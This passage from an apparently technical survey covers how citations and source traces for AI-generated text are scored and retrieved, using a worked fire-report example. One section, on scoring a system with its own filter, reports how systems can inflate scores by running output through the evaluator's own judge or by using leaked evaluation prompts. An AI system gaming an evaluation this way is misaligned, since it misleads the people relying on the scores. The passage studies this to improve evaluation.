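The fields also differ in who may see the sources. Lawyers have to give the court and the other side enough information to check a citation. Only people with permission may see a patient's notes. A reporter may promise a source anonymity, so a news organization might keep a complete trace for its editors and publish a version without the source's name.

Zhu et al. and Wei et al. record each trace as a document, a sentence and a relation. This format has no field for the speaker, the date or the legal status of a source. The triple for t3 would be (C, 2, quotation), which is correct but leaves out Ana Ruiz.

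## How a trace is scored

A trace can be scored by comparing it with source sentences that people have marked as correct, or by having a person, an entailment model or a large language model judge whether the cited text supports the generated sentence. The same trace can score well by one method and badly by the other.

### Comparing a trace with marked sources

Suppose annotators have marked the sources of the fire report, and a system returns this trace:

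| Target sentence | Marked sources | Returned sources | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A1, A2 | A2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| t2 | B1, B2 | C1, B2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| t3 | C2 | C2, C1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The macro average takes the mean over sentences:

$$\text{macro precision} = \frac{1 + 0.5 + 0.5}{3} = 0.67 \qquad \text{macro recall} = \frac{0.5 + 0.5 + 1}{3} = 0.67$$

The micro average pools all the links between target and source sentences before computing precision and recall. The system returned five links, the annotators marked five, and three appear in both lists, so micro precision and micro recall are both 3/5, or 0.60.

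In a macro average, a sentence with one source counts as much as a sentence that condenses ten pages, so a system that traces the easy sentences can score well even if it fails on the few that draw on many sources. Sentences with many sources dominate a micro average, and a complete failure on a one-source sentence barely lowers the score. The two averages can differ a lot in practice. In the dataset by Zhu and colleagues, target sentences have an average of 7.04 source sentences for single Chinese documents and 1.74 for single English documents.

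Neither average reflects how much an error matters to a reader. If the system returns only A2 for t1, a reader can't check the duration, but recall is still one half. The unneeded C1 for t3 takes a reader a few seconds to read, but it halves the precision. C1 also counts as an error for t2, although it gives the same number of patients as B1, because the annotators marked only B1. If a system returns nothing for a sentence, its precision is 0/0, so the evaluator has to choose a value and report the choice.

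Zhu and colleagues compute macro and micro F1 for both the source sentences and the relation labels, then average the four values into an overall score. One of their baselines picks the source sentences that share the longest sequence of text with the target and assigns no labels. Its macro and micro F1 for finding sources are both about 29 out of 100, but its overall score is 14.67 because both label scores count as zero. The overall score alone therefore doesn't show whether a system traced sources poorly or left out labels.

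Marking sources is slow. Eight graduate students spent about 510 hours on the 5,199 target sentences in this dataset, and they did not always agree. The marks apply only to the text the annotators read, so if another model writes a different report on the fire, someone has to mark its sources from scratch.

### Asking a judge about support

A judge needs only the sentence and the cited text, so an evaluator can score any new output. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built an early automatic test of this kind, called ALCE. It uses questions that a system answers from Wikipedia or the web, with sources cut into 100-word passages. The judge is TRUE, an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. Let $\phi(C, s) = 1$ if the judge finds that the passages in $C$, joined together, entail the sentence $s$, and 0 otherwise. ALCE then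 defines two scores:

- **Citation recall** belongs to a sentence. It is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and $\phi(C, s) = 1$, where $C$ contains all its citations. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation precision** belongs to a single citation $c$. It is 1 if the sentence has a citation recall of 1 and $c$ is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if it does not entail the sentence alone, $\phi(\{c\}, s) = 0$, and the others entail it without $c$, $\phi(C \setminus \{c\}, s) = 1$.

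ALCE averages recall over sentences and precision over citations. To score the trace above, we assume the judge accepts the subtraction in t2 (seven patients minus two) but does not accept Ana Ruiz's remark as proof that the exits were locked.

| Target sentence | Cited | Recall against marked sources | ALCE citation recall | Citations with precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | A2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 of 1 |
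| t2 | C1, B2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| t3 | C2, C1 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

Citation recall is 1/3 and citation precision is 2/5. Sentence t2 now gets full marks, because the judge accepts C1 and B2 together as support for it. Sentence t3 scores zero, and no trace could raise its score, because the problem is in the sentence itself. A single score for writing and citing makes sense when one system does both, but when a system traces text that someone else wrote, the score partly measures the other writer's work.

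ALCE's precision can penalize a complete trace when a sentence has several sources. The complete trace of t2 is B1, B2 and C1, none of which entails the whole sentence alone. Without B1, the judge can still infer t2 from B2 and C1, so ALCE counts B1 as irrelevant. Without C1, it can infer t2 from B1 and B2, so C1 also counts as irrelevant. The complete trace therefore gets a precision of 1/3, while the shorter trace with B2 and C1 gets 1. Gao and colleagues did not want to penalize redundant citations, because human writers often add them for credibility, but they acknowledge that the method overlooks partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) shows the same error in a real answer, where ALCE rejects a reasonable citation because it supports only one of the sentence's claims.

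*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapts the scores to long documents in a test called LongBench-Cite. GPT-4o replaces the entailment model and gives each sentence a citation recall of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. A citation has a precision of 1 if it supports at least part of the sentence, whatever the other citations contain. Under these rules, t1 would probably get a recall of 0.5 for A2 alone, and all three sources of t2 would count as precise.

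LongBench-Cite also gives full recall to some sentences without citations, if GPT-4o classifies them as introducing, connecting, summarizing or reasoning from other parts of the answer. This is sensible for phrases like "In summary" but less suitable for tracing. If the fire report had stated both times before t1, GPT-4o could have classified t1 as reasoning from them and given it full recall without a source.

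### Scoring higher by citing more

A system can raise its citation recall by citing more text. If it cites all six source sentences for every sentence of the fire report, the judge sees the whole input each time. Citation recall then rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the most this judge would give any trace of the report. The excess citation is easy to spot because ALCE's precision falls from 0.40 to 0.17, as 15 of the 18 citations now score 0.

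Excessive citation is harder to spot when one citation can cover a range of sentences, as in LongBench-Cite. A citation running from A1 to C2 supports t1 completely, so recall and precision are both 1, but the reader still has to search the whole input. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report citation length, the average number of tokens in a cited snippet. GPT-4o's citations averaged 220 tokens, or about six sentences.

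On government reports, GLM-4 reached a citation F1 of 87.1 with citations averaging 188 tokens. LongCite-9B, which Zhang and colleagues trained, reached 68.2 with citations averaging 86 tokens. They attribute the gap to an unfair advantage from longer citations. This is plausible, but they did not compare the models at equal citation lengths, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to length. Average length per snippet can also mislead, because twenty short citations have the same average as one of that length. The total amount of text cited for each sentence would show both long citations and large numbers of short ones.

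A system can also score well by writing only what is easy to support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly shared evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's assessors gave the highest support score, 0.84, to a system whose answers fully stated only 6% of the essential facts, the lowest share among the 20 systems whose content they checked by hand. The system that fully stated the most essential facts, 39%, had a support score of 0.36.

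A supported answer is not necessarily correct. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model answer yes-or-no medical questions and then looked up citations for its explanations. When the model read retrieved documents before answering, its accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but citation recall fell from 59% to 49%.

### How often judges and people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

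$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Judge compared with people | Material | Kappa, recall | Kappa, precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, as used in ALCE | Answers from 100-word passages | 0.70 | 0.53 | Gao and colleagues |
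| TRUE, as used in ALCE | Answers from long documents | 0.25 | 0.15 | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Answers from long documents | 0.59 | 0.66 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Two medical entailment models | Medical answers | 0.18–0.26 | 0.19–0.22 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Medical answers | 0.41 | 0.41 | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical answers | 0.59 | 0.54 | Wang and colleagues |
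| Mistral-7B | Medical answers | 0.62 | 0.42 | Wang and colleagues |
| Medical experts with one another | Medical answers | 0.83 | 0.66 | Wang and colleagues |

A judge that works on one kind of text can fail on another. TRUE's judgments matched people's fairly well on the material Gao and colleagues chose it for, but poorly on long documents. One likely reason, which *ALiiCE* describes, is that joined passages can exceed an entailment model's input limit, so part of the evidence is lost.

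In the medical results, the models specialized for medicine did worst, and two small general models agreed with the doctors more often than GPT-4o did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the open models may have been trained on more medical literature, but they could not check this. They also point out that some judgments need knowledge from outside the source. For example, a doctor knows that raised troponin, a protein in the blood, indicates an injured heart. A reader who relies only on the text would reject a citation that a doctor accepts, so an evaluator has to decide which reader the judge should imitate. The doctors agreed with each other less on precision than on recall, which limits how well any judge can match them.

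The largest comparison is *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), which compared GPT-4o with NIST's trained assessors on answers from 45 systems. Each judge rated whether a cited passage gave an answer sentence full, partial or no support. GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on 56% of the 6,742 sentence-passage pairs that the assessors judged without seeing the model's label. Based on the published label counts, chance alone would give 34% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.33, though Thakur and colleagues call the agreement high. GPT-4o was also more lenient, finding no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors.

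On a separate set of topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it. Agreement rose to 72%, but this is weak evidence that the labels were right, because people may simply accept a label they have been shown.

The assessors made mistakes too. Another person independently judged a sample of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed. On pairs the assessors had labeled without seeing GPT-4o's label, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the assessor 31%, and with neither 18%. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of the answer sentence, or labeled a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. One additional reader can't establish who was right, but the result shows that human labels shouldn't be assumed correct.

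Agreement is much better on the ranking of systems. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of systems in two rankings, was above 0.79 in 2024, meaning that GPT-4o and the assessors put about nine pairs in ten in the same order. In 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues again found that a model judge, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, largely reproduced the assessors' ranking, but it scored nearly every system higher than they did. One system got 0.41 from the assessors and 0.68 from the model, and moved from 28th place to 16th. An error that affects all systems similarly makes the scores unreliable but leaves the ranking mostly intact. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of conversational systems in which the rankings matched perfectly while agreement on individual labels was as low as 0.12. A developer can therefore use such a judge to choose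 between two systems, but a lawyer checking whether one sentence is supported needs the individual label to be right.

The TREC comparisons also don't show how well a judge combines several sources, which is the hardest part of tracing. To save money, the organizers had judges check only the first passage cited for each sentence. If a system cites A1 and A2 for t1, the judge sees A1 alone and can rate t1 as partially supported at most, which counts as 0.5.

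Newer judges may do better than GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B, which are far behind the best models of late 2026, but the recent models in Verma's test still missed many wrong page citations. In *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded long answers about cryptocurrency for qualities such as relevance and data consistency. Its exact scores did not match those of human annotators, but it reliably found the critical failures. If the same holds for judging support, a model judge would be more useful for flagging sentences for a person to check than for producing a final score.

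### Scoring a system with its own filter

Many systems check their output before showing it and drop the sentences that a judge labels unsupported. If the evaluator then uses the same judge, the score is close to perfect regardless of the judge's accuracy.

Suppose a system writes 100 sentences, of which 60 are supported. A judge accepts 90% of the supported sentences and 30% of the unsupported ones, so it accepts 54 + 12 = 66. The system keeps these and deletes the rest. The share of supported sentences rises from 60% to 54/66, or 82%. But the judge's score rises from 66% to 100%, because the 12 unsupported sentences that remain are the ones it wrongly accepted.

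Gao and colleagues measured a mild form of this. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. This selection improved recall, but the automatic score overstated the gain. On one set of questions, automatic recall rose from 75.3 to 83.9, while recall as judged by people rose from 74.7 to 79.3. On another, the gain was 10.2 points by the automatic score and 8.9 by human judgment.

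The distortion can be far larger. Dietz and colleagues reordered the search results submitted to the 2024 TREC track using UMBRELA, a model judge that rates how relevant a document is to a query. People found the reordered results better. But when UMBRELA also scored the results, twelve systems scored above 0.95, while the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on human judgments. This experiment concerned relevance, not support, but the mechanism is the same.

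Dietz, Li and colleagues (*Insider Knowledge*, 2026) built a system that runs its citations through the evaluator's own support check and discards those that fail. They found that systems can get near-perfect scores when parts of an evaluation, such as its prompts, leak or are easy to guess. This can happen without cheating, since evaluators often publish their prompts and developers may have good reasons to use the same model as the evaluator.

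Using a different judge for the evaluation helps. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports that its evaluation method withstood this kind of attack when it combined a model from another family with explicit links to the documents. But different models can share mistakes. On the disputed pairs from TREC, Llama-3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o (kappa up to 0.60) much more than with the assessors. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators also check a sample by hand and report the judge's sensitivity (how often it accepts supported sentences) and specificity (how often it rejects unsupported ones). An evaluator can use these rates to correct a score. In the example before filtering, (0.66 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) gives the true 60%. After filtering, the same formula gives 117%, because the judge's error rates no longer match those measured in the sample.

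Marked sources avoid the problem only if the people who mark them work independently of the systems under test. For the dataset by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o proposed the sources and labels, and annotators then corrected them and added what was missing. The researchers scored 11 models against the result, including GPT-4o. If the annotators missed one of GPT-4o's mistakes, the scoring would reward GPT-4o for repeating it and penalize a model that avoided it.

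## Choosing how much text to point to

A citation links a piece of generated text to a piece of source text, and the system's designer can choose the size of each. The generated piece is usually a whole sentence or a single claim within it. The source piece can be a phrase, a sentence, a paragraph or a document. Smaller pieces take less time to read, but they can lose the context that gives them their meaning.

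### Splitting a sentence into claims

The trace of t2, "Seven people went to hospital and five were still there on Monday night", doesn't record which sources support which half. Splitting the sentence solves this:

| Claim | Sources |
|---|---|
| Seven people went to hospital. | B1 or C1, either of which is enough |
| Five of the seven people were still in hospital on Monday night. | B1 and B2 together |

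The wording of the second claim has changed because "Five were still there" means little by itself. Whoever splits the sentence has to add who the five were and where they were. Researchers use the term decontextualization for rewriting a claim so that it stands alone but keeps its meaning.

The added words can be wrong. Suppose a model writes, "Five residents were still in hospital on Monday night." No document identifies the patients, and some could have been firefighters, though "residents" seems to fit because the news article calls Ana Ruiz a resident. A checker would mark t2 as faulty because it found no support for "residents", a word t2 doesn't contain. A wrong date can do more harm. If the hospital had issued a second statement a week later, a model that filled in the wrong Monday could trace the claim to that statement.

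Such errors are fairly common. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, which summarizes several documents by first extracting claims from them. In a sample of those claims, 12% had a wrong person, time or place filled in. *VetScore* (2026) checked how a model had split 120 passages of veterinary advice and found problems in 11, including five splits that slightly changed the meaning and two that left a pronoun unexplained. Correcting them barely changed the average score for the advice, but a reader checking one of the affected claims could still be misled.

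Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, try to limit these errors with a method called Claimify. A language model first removes anything unverifiable, such as an opinion. It then looks for ambiguity and continues only if readers would probably agree on one meaning. Finally, it splits the sentence and puts inferred words in square brackets so that readers know which words to distrust first, as in "Five [of the seven people] were still [in hospital] on Monday night."

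Metropolitansky and Larson compared four splitting methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to run all of them. The original sentence and its context entailed 99.0% of Claimify's claims, 99.2% of VeriScore's, 96.6% of SAFE's and 89.1% of DnD's. But VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the verifiable details, compared with 88% for Claimify, so a tracing system built on VeriScore would leave many details without a source. Claimify has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it discards an ambiguous sentence completely, even if part of it is clear. That makes sense in fact-checking, but a tracing system should fall back to citing sources for the whole sentence.

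It is also not obvious when to stop splitting claims. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. It splits into one claim for each state, but someone could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists."

Claims that are too small can match the wrong source. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships", from a text about a Swedish footballer. A document about another Ann Jansson could appear to confirm it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the mix-up. Adding her date of birth and her club as well would make the claim harder to support, because many documents about the right person don't mention them. Gunjal and Durrett therefore want a claim to identify its subject uniquely with as little added information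 as possible. If $M$ is the set of wordings that are specific enough, and $E(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support wording $m$, the best wording is

$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in M} |E(m)|$$

To measure the harm from unnecessary detail, Gunjal and Durrett had a model add context to claims from ChatGPT's answers, then generated articles that supported the original claim but left out one of the added details. With a loosely worded prompt for adding context, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported. With a stricter prompt, 3.9% did. They inspected these cases and judged the context excessive in 72.5% of those from the loose prompt and 43.8% of those from the stricter one, or about 10% and 2% of all claims.

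A missing detail can also lead to a correct verdict with the wrong source. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence that calls Stephen Miller "the architect" of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A splitter might shorten it to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search might then confirm this with a page about a Miller who designs buildings. In their test, 7–10% of claims lost their support when they restored the full context. A fact-checker who only wants the verdict might tolerate this, but tracing has to find the right source. This error should be rarer with a closed set of documents than with the web searches in their test, since fewer namesakes will appear.

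Splitting is therefore most useful when the system also finds separate evidence for each smaller claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improved verdicts in that case, but had no effect or made them worse when the evidence was coarse or the labels on the smaller claims were unreliable. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes using the smaller claims to find evidence but judging that evidence against the full claim. For t2, a system could search for "five were still there" and then check whether the results support the whole sentence.

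A system can also avoid rewriting by placing citations inside the sentence, as in "Seven people went to hospital (B1, C1) and five were still there on Monday night (B1, B2)." *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations* (2024) provides 10,000 examples of this format from Wikipedia. Models needed training on such examples to produce the format well. Larger models wrote better answers but not better citations.

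### Phrase, sentence, paragraph or document

The fire report shows what a reader gains and loses with each source unit:

| Citation unit | For t3, "The exits were locked" | For "five were still there" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "the exits were locked" | "Two of them went home" |
| Sentence | All of C2, with Ana Ruiz as the speaker | All of B2, but "them" is unexplained |
| Paragraph | C1 and C2 | B1 and B2, which explain "them" |

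The phrase is the worst choice for t3 because it repeats the report's words exactly but leaves out that they come from a resident. The sentence is enough for t3, but not for the number of patients, which also needs B1. Citing the whole document would include everything, but in a real news article the reader might have to search through forty sentences.

Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *LAQuer*, used news summaries with sources marked by people to measure how much a reader would have to read. The table gives the average number of characters:

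| Source text shown | To check one claim | To check a whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases | 128 | 231 |
| Sentences | 279 | 485 |
| Documents | 4,680 | 7,227 |

For a whole output sentence, pointing to source sentences instead of whole documents cuts the reading by 93%. Pointing only to phrases within those sentences saves another 254 characters, roughly three or four lines of print. Hirsch and colleagues say that phrases for one claim take 54% less reading than phrases for a whole sentence, but they compared 128 characters with 279, which is the figure for source sentences. Phrases for a whole sentence take 231 characters, so the saving is 45%.

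Guan measured reading time directly. Three graduate students each judged 255 claims from each of three systems, without knowing which system had produced them:

| Citation | Average cited text per claim | Average time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | 95 tokens | 31 seconds |
| Span (a short stretch of text) | 34 tokens | 14 seconds |
| Span tied to a claim (CAMS) | 22 tokens | 9 seconds |

Most of the saving came from replacing passages with spans. The further drop from 14 to 9 seconds is harder to explain, because CAMS also cited less text. With both kinds of span, the students took about 0.41 seconds per cited token, so shorter text alone could account for the difference. Guan acknowledges that the study can't separate the two causes. The students also judged different claims for each system, and well-supported claims may be quicker to confirm. They considered 89% of CAMS's claims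 fully supported, against 82% and 68% for the other two systems.

The study's design probably favours short citations, because the students could see only the cited text. They marked a claim as unsupported if that text was insufficient. A lawyer or reporter would look at the surrounding paragraph, which takes time the study did not measure.

Faster checking can also be less accurate. In an experiment for *HoT* (2025), 63 students had up to two minutes to decide whether a model had solved a short maths or reading problem correctly. Students who saw highlights linking facts in the question to steps in the answer took 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 for those without highlights. They accepted more of the correct answers (84% against 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% against 72%). Results varied widely between students, and nobody had to search a long document. Even so, a study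 of citation units should include false claims with plausible citations and count how many readers catch.

Readers use links for more than checking. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked phrases in a summary to passages in the source. In its study, some people started with the summary and others with the source, using the links as an index. The study covered only one kind of source text and a narrow kind of question.

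### Letting the reader choose the phrase

A system can't predict which part of a sentence a reader will doubt, so LAQuer lets the reader highlight a phrase in the generated text and ask for its source. If someone highlights "five were still there", the system writes a standalone claim, such as "Five of the seven people were still in hospital on Monday night." It then searches the documents for spans that support this claim. If the text already has citations, it can limit the search to the cited material.

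Hirsch and colleagues tested this on summaries of several news articles and on long answers to questions. The best method asked a language model to find the spans. The reader then had far less to read, but the shorter text supported fewer claims:

| Task | Shown to the reader | Average length in content words | Supported, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | All documents | 1,682 | 92% |
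| News summaries | Spans found by the model | 32 | 39% |
| Long answers | All documents | 4,637 | 91% |
| Long answers | Spans found by the model | 38 | 60% |

The researchers made the human judgments themselves, on only 20 examples per row. The drop measured with an entailment model was similar for the summaries (from 85% to 50%) but smaller for the long answers (from 71% to 65%).

Many of the failures came from missing context. In one case, the model found the text about the "issues" in a confirmation hearing but left out the text saying the hearing was for the Supreme Court. A strict judge has to reject that citation, but a reader who can see the surrounding lines may find the missing fact immediately.

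### A test of larger units

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that asking models to cite single sentences makes their citations worse. They split each document into numbered chunks of $k$ consecutive sentences, with $k$ set to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. A model then answered a question about the document and cited chunk numbers as it wrote. It always received the whole document, so changing $k$ changed only the numbering. They tested four open-weight models, with 8, 20, 70 and 120 billion parameters, on 585 English queries from LongBench-Cite.

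Larger chunks also contain more text, which could improve the citations by itself. Two chunks contain 2 sentences when $k = 1$ and 16 when $k = 8$. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated the amount of text cited for each statement,

$$V = \text{number of cited chunks} \times k$$

and sorted the statements into ranges of $V$ after the models had written them. They compared chunk sizes only within a range. Another language model judged the citations, which gave a citation F1 for each statement.

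Four models and four ranges give 16 settings. This table shows the chunk size with the highest F1 in each:

| Sentences cited ($V$) | Largest possible $k$ | Llama 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8–15 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16–31 | 16 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 32–63 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 16 |

The best chunk size was 4 or 8 sentences in 12 of the 16 settings, and the smallest available size was never the best. Compared with the smallest size, the best size raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Moving each model from single sentences to its best overall chunk size changed answer correctness by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

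Wang and colleagues suggest that citing single sentences separates facts that belong together. In their example, the model cites the sentence that names Alberic III but not the nearby sentences that describe how he was related to someone else. B2 has the same weakness because it leaves "them" unexplained.

The chunk size can also change which model looks best. For statements citing 16–31 sentences, the 120-billion-parameter model came last of the four at $k = 2$ and first at $k = 16$. A benchmark that tests only one size could therefore give a misleading ranking.

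The count of 12 is weaker evidence for a best size of 4 to 8 sentences than it seems. Statements that cite only 4–7 sentences can't have a chunk of 8. In 9 of the 16 settings, the best size was the largest one possible, so F1 might have kept rising with larger chunks.

Sorting the statements afterwards creates another problem. Suppose a model correctly traces t1 to A1 and A2 in a longer fire log. With single sentences, $V = 2$. With chunks of eight, both sentences could lie in one chunk, so $V = 8$. This puts the statement in the 8–15 range, where it is compared with statements for which a model listed at least eight separate sentences. Those statements are likely to be more complicated, or to have careless citations. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this range has 339 statements at $k = 1$ and 1,077 at $k = 8$. Wang and colleagues reply that unequal numbers don't invalidate a comparison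 of quality, but the two groups may also contain different kinds of statements.

### Whether the score favours large chunks

Wang and colleagues count a chunk as relevant if it contains some key information from the statement. This rule makes precision easier to achieve with larger chunks. Suppose a model cites $V$ sentences, of which $R$ are relevant. With single sentences, precision is $R/V$. If the same text forms $V/k$ chunks, each relevant chunk can hold at most $k$ relevant sentences, so there are at least $R/k$ relevant chunks:

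$$\text{precision}_k \geq \frac{R/k}{V/k} = \frac{R}{V}$$

Regrouping the same text can therefore raise precision but never lower it. If three of eight cited sentences are relevant, precision is 3/8. If the same eight sentences are grouped into two chunks and each chunk contains a relevant sentence, precision is 1. In the experiment, precision rose steadily with chunk size in 15 of the 16 settings.

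Wang and colleagues give two answers to this objection. First, they argue that recall doesn't have the same bias, because the judge reads all the cited text together. If larger chunks were always better, recall should keep rising with chunk size, but it peaked below the largest size in 15 of 16 settings. Second, a model could get high precision at $k = 1$ by citing only the most relevant sentence. The models instead cited extra sentences, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that models work with longer stretches of text.

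The recall results show that very large chunks can be harmful, but not that small ones are. Recall was highest at one or two sentences in 9 of the 16 settings, so much of the advantage of medium-sized chunks comes from precision, which is the biased score. Wang and colleagues also compared their automatic judge with people on 200 statements, and the F1 scores matched exactly 81% of the time. But the people used the same rule for relevant chunks, so this comparison can't test the rule. The share of cited sentences or tokens that are relevant would be a fairer measure.

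The extra sentences are a problem whatever the score. Among statements citing 8–15 sentences at $k = 1$, models cited about nine separate sentences, and the judge found only 30–39% of them relevant. A reader would have to find all nine and discard most of them. A model told to cite single sentences may still cite many of them, though training or prompting it to cite less might fix this.

While scoring the 200 statements, Wang and colleagues often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, finding the relevant part became the main work. They did not measure readers' effort and present this as an impression. They call for studies of how long readers take and how often they succeed.

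### A practical rule

Until such studies exist, a sensible default is to cite the shortest run of whole sentences that lets a reader check the claim without opening the rest of the document. That would be A1 and A2 for t1, B1 and B2 for the number of patients still in hospital, and C2 plus the speaker's name for t3. If the evidence lies far apart, several short citations are better than one long range.

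The right length also depends on the task. In the 16–31 range, the 70-billion-parameter model did best with chunks of 16 sentences on summaries of government reports, which draw on long continuous passages. On questions that combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, it did best with chunks of 4. Wang and colleagues used half of the queries to choose a chunk size for each type of task, then tested it on the other half. The chosen sizes raised F1 by 16–30% over single sentences, though this F1 uses the same generous precision score. A developer could run a similar trial with real readers, timing them and counting the errors they catch.

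A system can also cite a larger unit and highlight a smaller one inside it. For t3, it could show the paragraph from the news article and highlight all of C2. The reader sees the highlighted sentence first and can read the rest of the paragraph if that sentence isn't enough.

*MAPLE* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller version of this design, with phrases highlighted inside cited sentences. Eleven models summarized particular aspects, such as the dose or the side effects, of 152 melanoma trial abstracts. F1 was 86–91% for the cited sentences and 66–85% for the phrases. The models usually highlighted too little, and even the one that found the most phrases missed about a fifth of those the annotator marked. A reader who saw only the phrases would miss that evidence, but it might still be in the cited sentence. People also disagreed more about phrases than about sentences, so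 part of the gap in F1 may come from unclear phrase boundaries. The abstracts averaged only about 14 sentences, which makes finding the right sentence much easier than in a long contract or patient record.

A developer who uses two citation units should score them separately, because a change can improve one and harm the other. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports results for models that cite both a document and an exact span. A new citation method raised a Qwen model's span F1 from 6 to 24 but lowered its document F1 from 58 to 49. For a Gemma model, it raised document F1 from 37 to 43 but lowered span F1 from 29 to 21.

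## Finding the source sentences after the text is written

A program can trace a finished text to its source sentences by comparing it with the documents supplied for it. The program needs no access to the model that wrote the text, so it can also trace an old report or one that an editor has changed. But comparison alone can't establish which sentences the model used. Wei and colleagues instead train a model to record its sources as it writes.

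The simplest method, direct prompting, gives a language model all the documents and asks for the sources of each target sentence. The main alternative is to retrieve first and judge afterwards:

1. Split the documents into numbered sentences and index them so that a program can search them.
2. For each target sentence, retrieve a short list of candidate source sentences.
3. Have a model judge which candidates are really sources.
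4. Check the documents again for sources that the earlier steps missed.

The judge can only choose from the candidates it receives, so a source missed in step 2 stays missing unless step 4 recovers it.

### Three ways to retrieve candidates

Zhu and colleagues use three retrievers. The first, BM25, scores a source sentence by the words it shares with the target sentence. Rare words count for more, and long source sentences lose some credit because they contain more words that could match by chance. For target sentence $t$ and source sentence $s$, the score is

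$$\text{BM25}(t, s) = \sum_{w \in t} \text{IDF}(w) \cdot \frac{f(w,s)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(w,s) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|s|/L\right)}$$

where $\text{IDF}(w)$ is higher the fewer source sentences contain the word $w$, $f(w,s)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $s$, $|s|$ is the length of $s$ and $L$ is the average sentence length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter.

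The second retriever uses dense embeddings. A neural network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and it is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. This retriever can match "physician" with "doctor", which BM25 can't.

The third looks for the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. It works best for copied or lightly edited text.

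For each target sentence, each of the three retrievers returns its ten best source sentences, and a source sentence becomes a candidate only if at least two retrievers return it. The three lists have 30 places in total and each candidate fills at least two, so a target sentence has at most 15 candidates.

### Why word matching misses a source of t1

The sources of t1, "It took three and a half hours to control the fire", are the time of the alarm (A1) and the time when the fire was under control (A2). With common settings ($k_1 = 1.2$, $b = 0.75$), BM25 ranks the six source sentences like this:

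| Source sentence | Words shared with t1 | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| A2 (under control at 05:44) | the, fire, control | 3.62 |
| C1 (seven people taken to hospital) | to, the | 1.83 |
| C2 (the exits were locked) | a, the | 1.83 |
| A1 (alarm at 02:14) | the | 0.51 |
| B1, B2 (hospital statement) | none | 0 |

A1 ranks below two sentences unrelated to the duration. If the program ignores common words such as "the", as many do, A1 scores zero. The writer replaced the two times with their difference, so nothing in t1 resembles "02:14". Ranking by longest common subsequence also puts A1 too low, because t1 shares two words in order with A2, C1 and C2, but only one with A1.

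The example has only six source sentences, so a list of ten includes A1. In a real fire log with hundreds of lines, dozens might mention the fire or its control, and A1 could fall far outside the top ten. The dense retriever is more likely to find it, because an alarm is related to a fire. But BM25 and the longest common subsequence both depend on shared words, so they tend to miss the same sentences. If both miss A1, the two-retriever rule discards it even when the dense retriever has found it.

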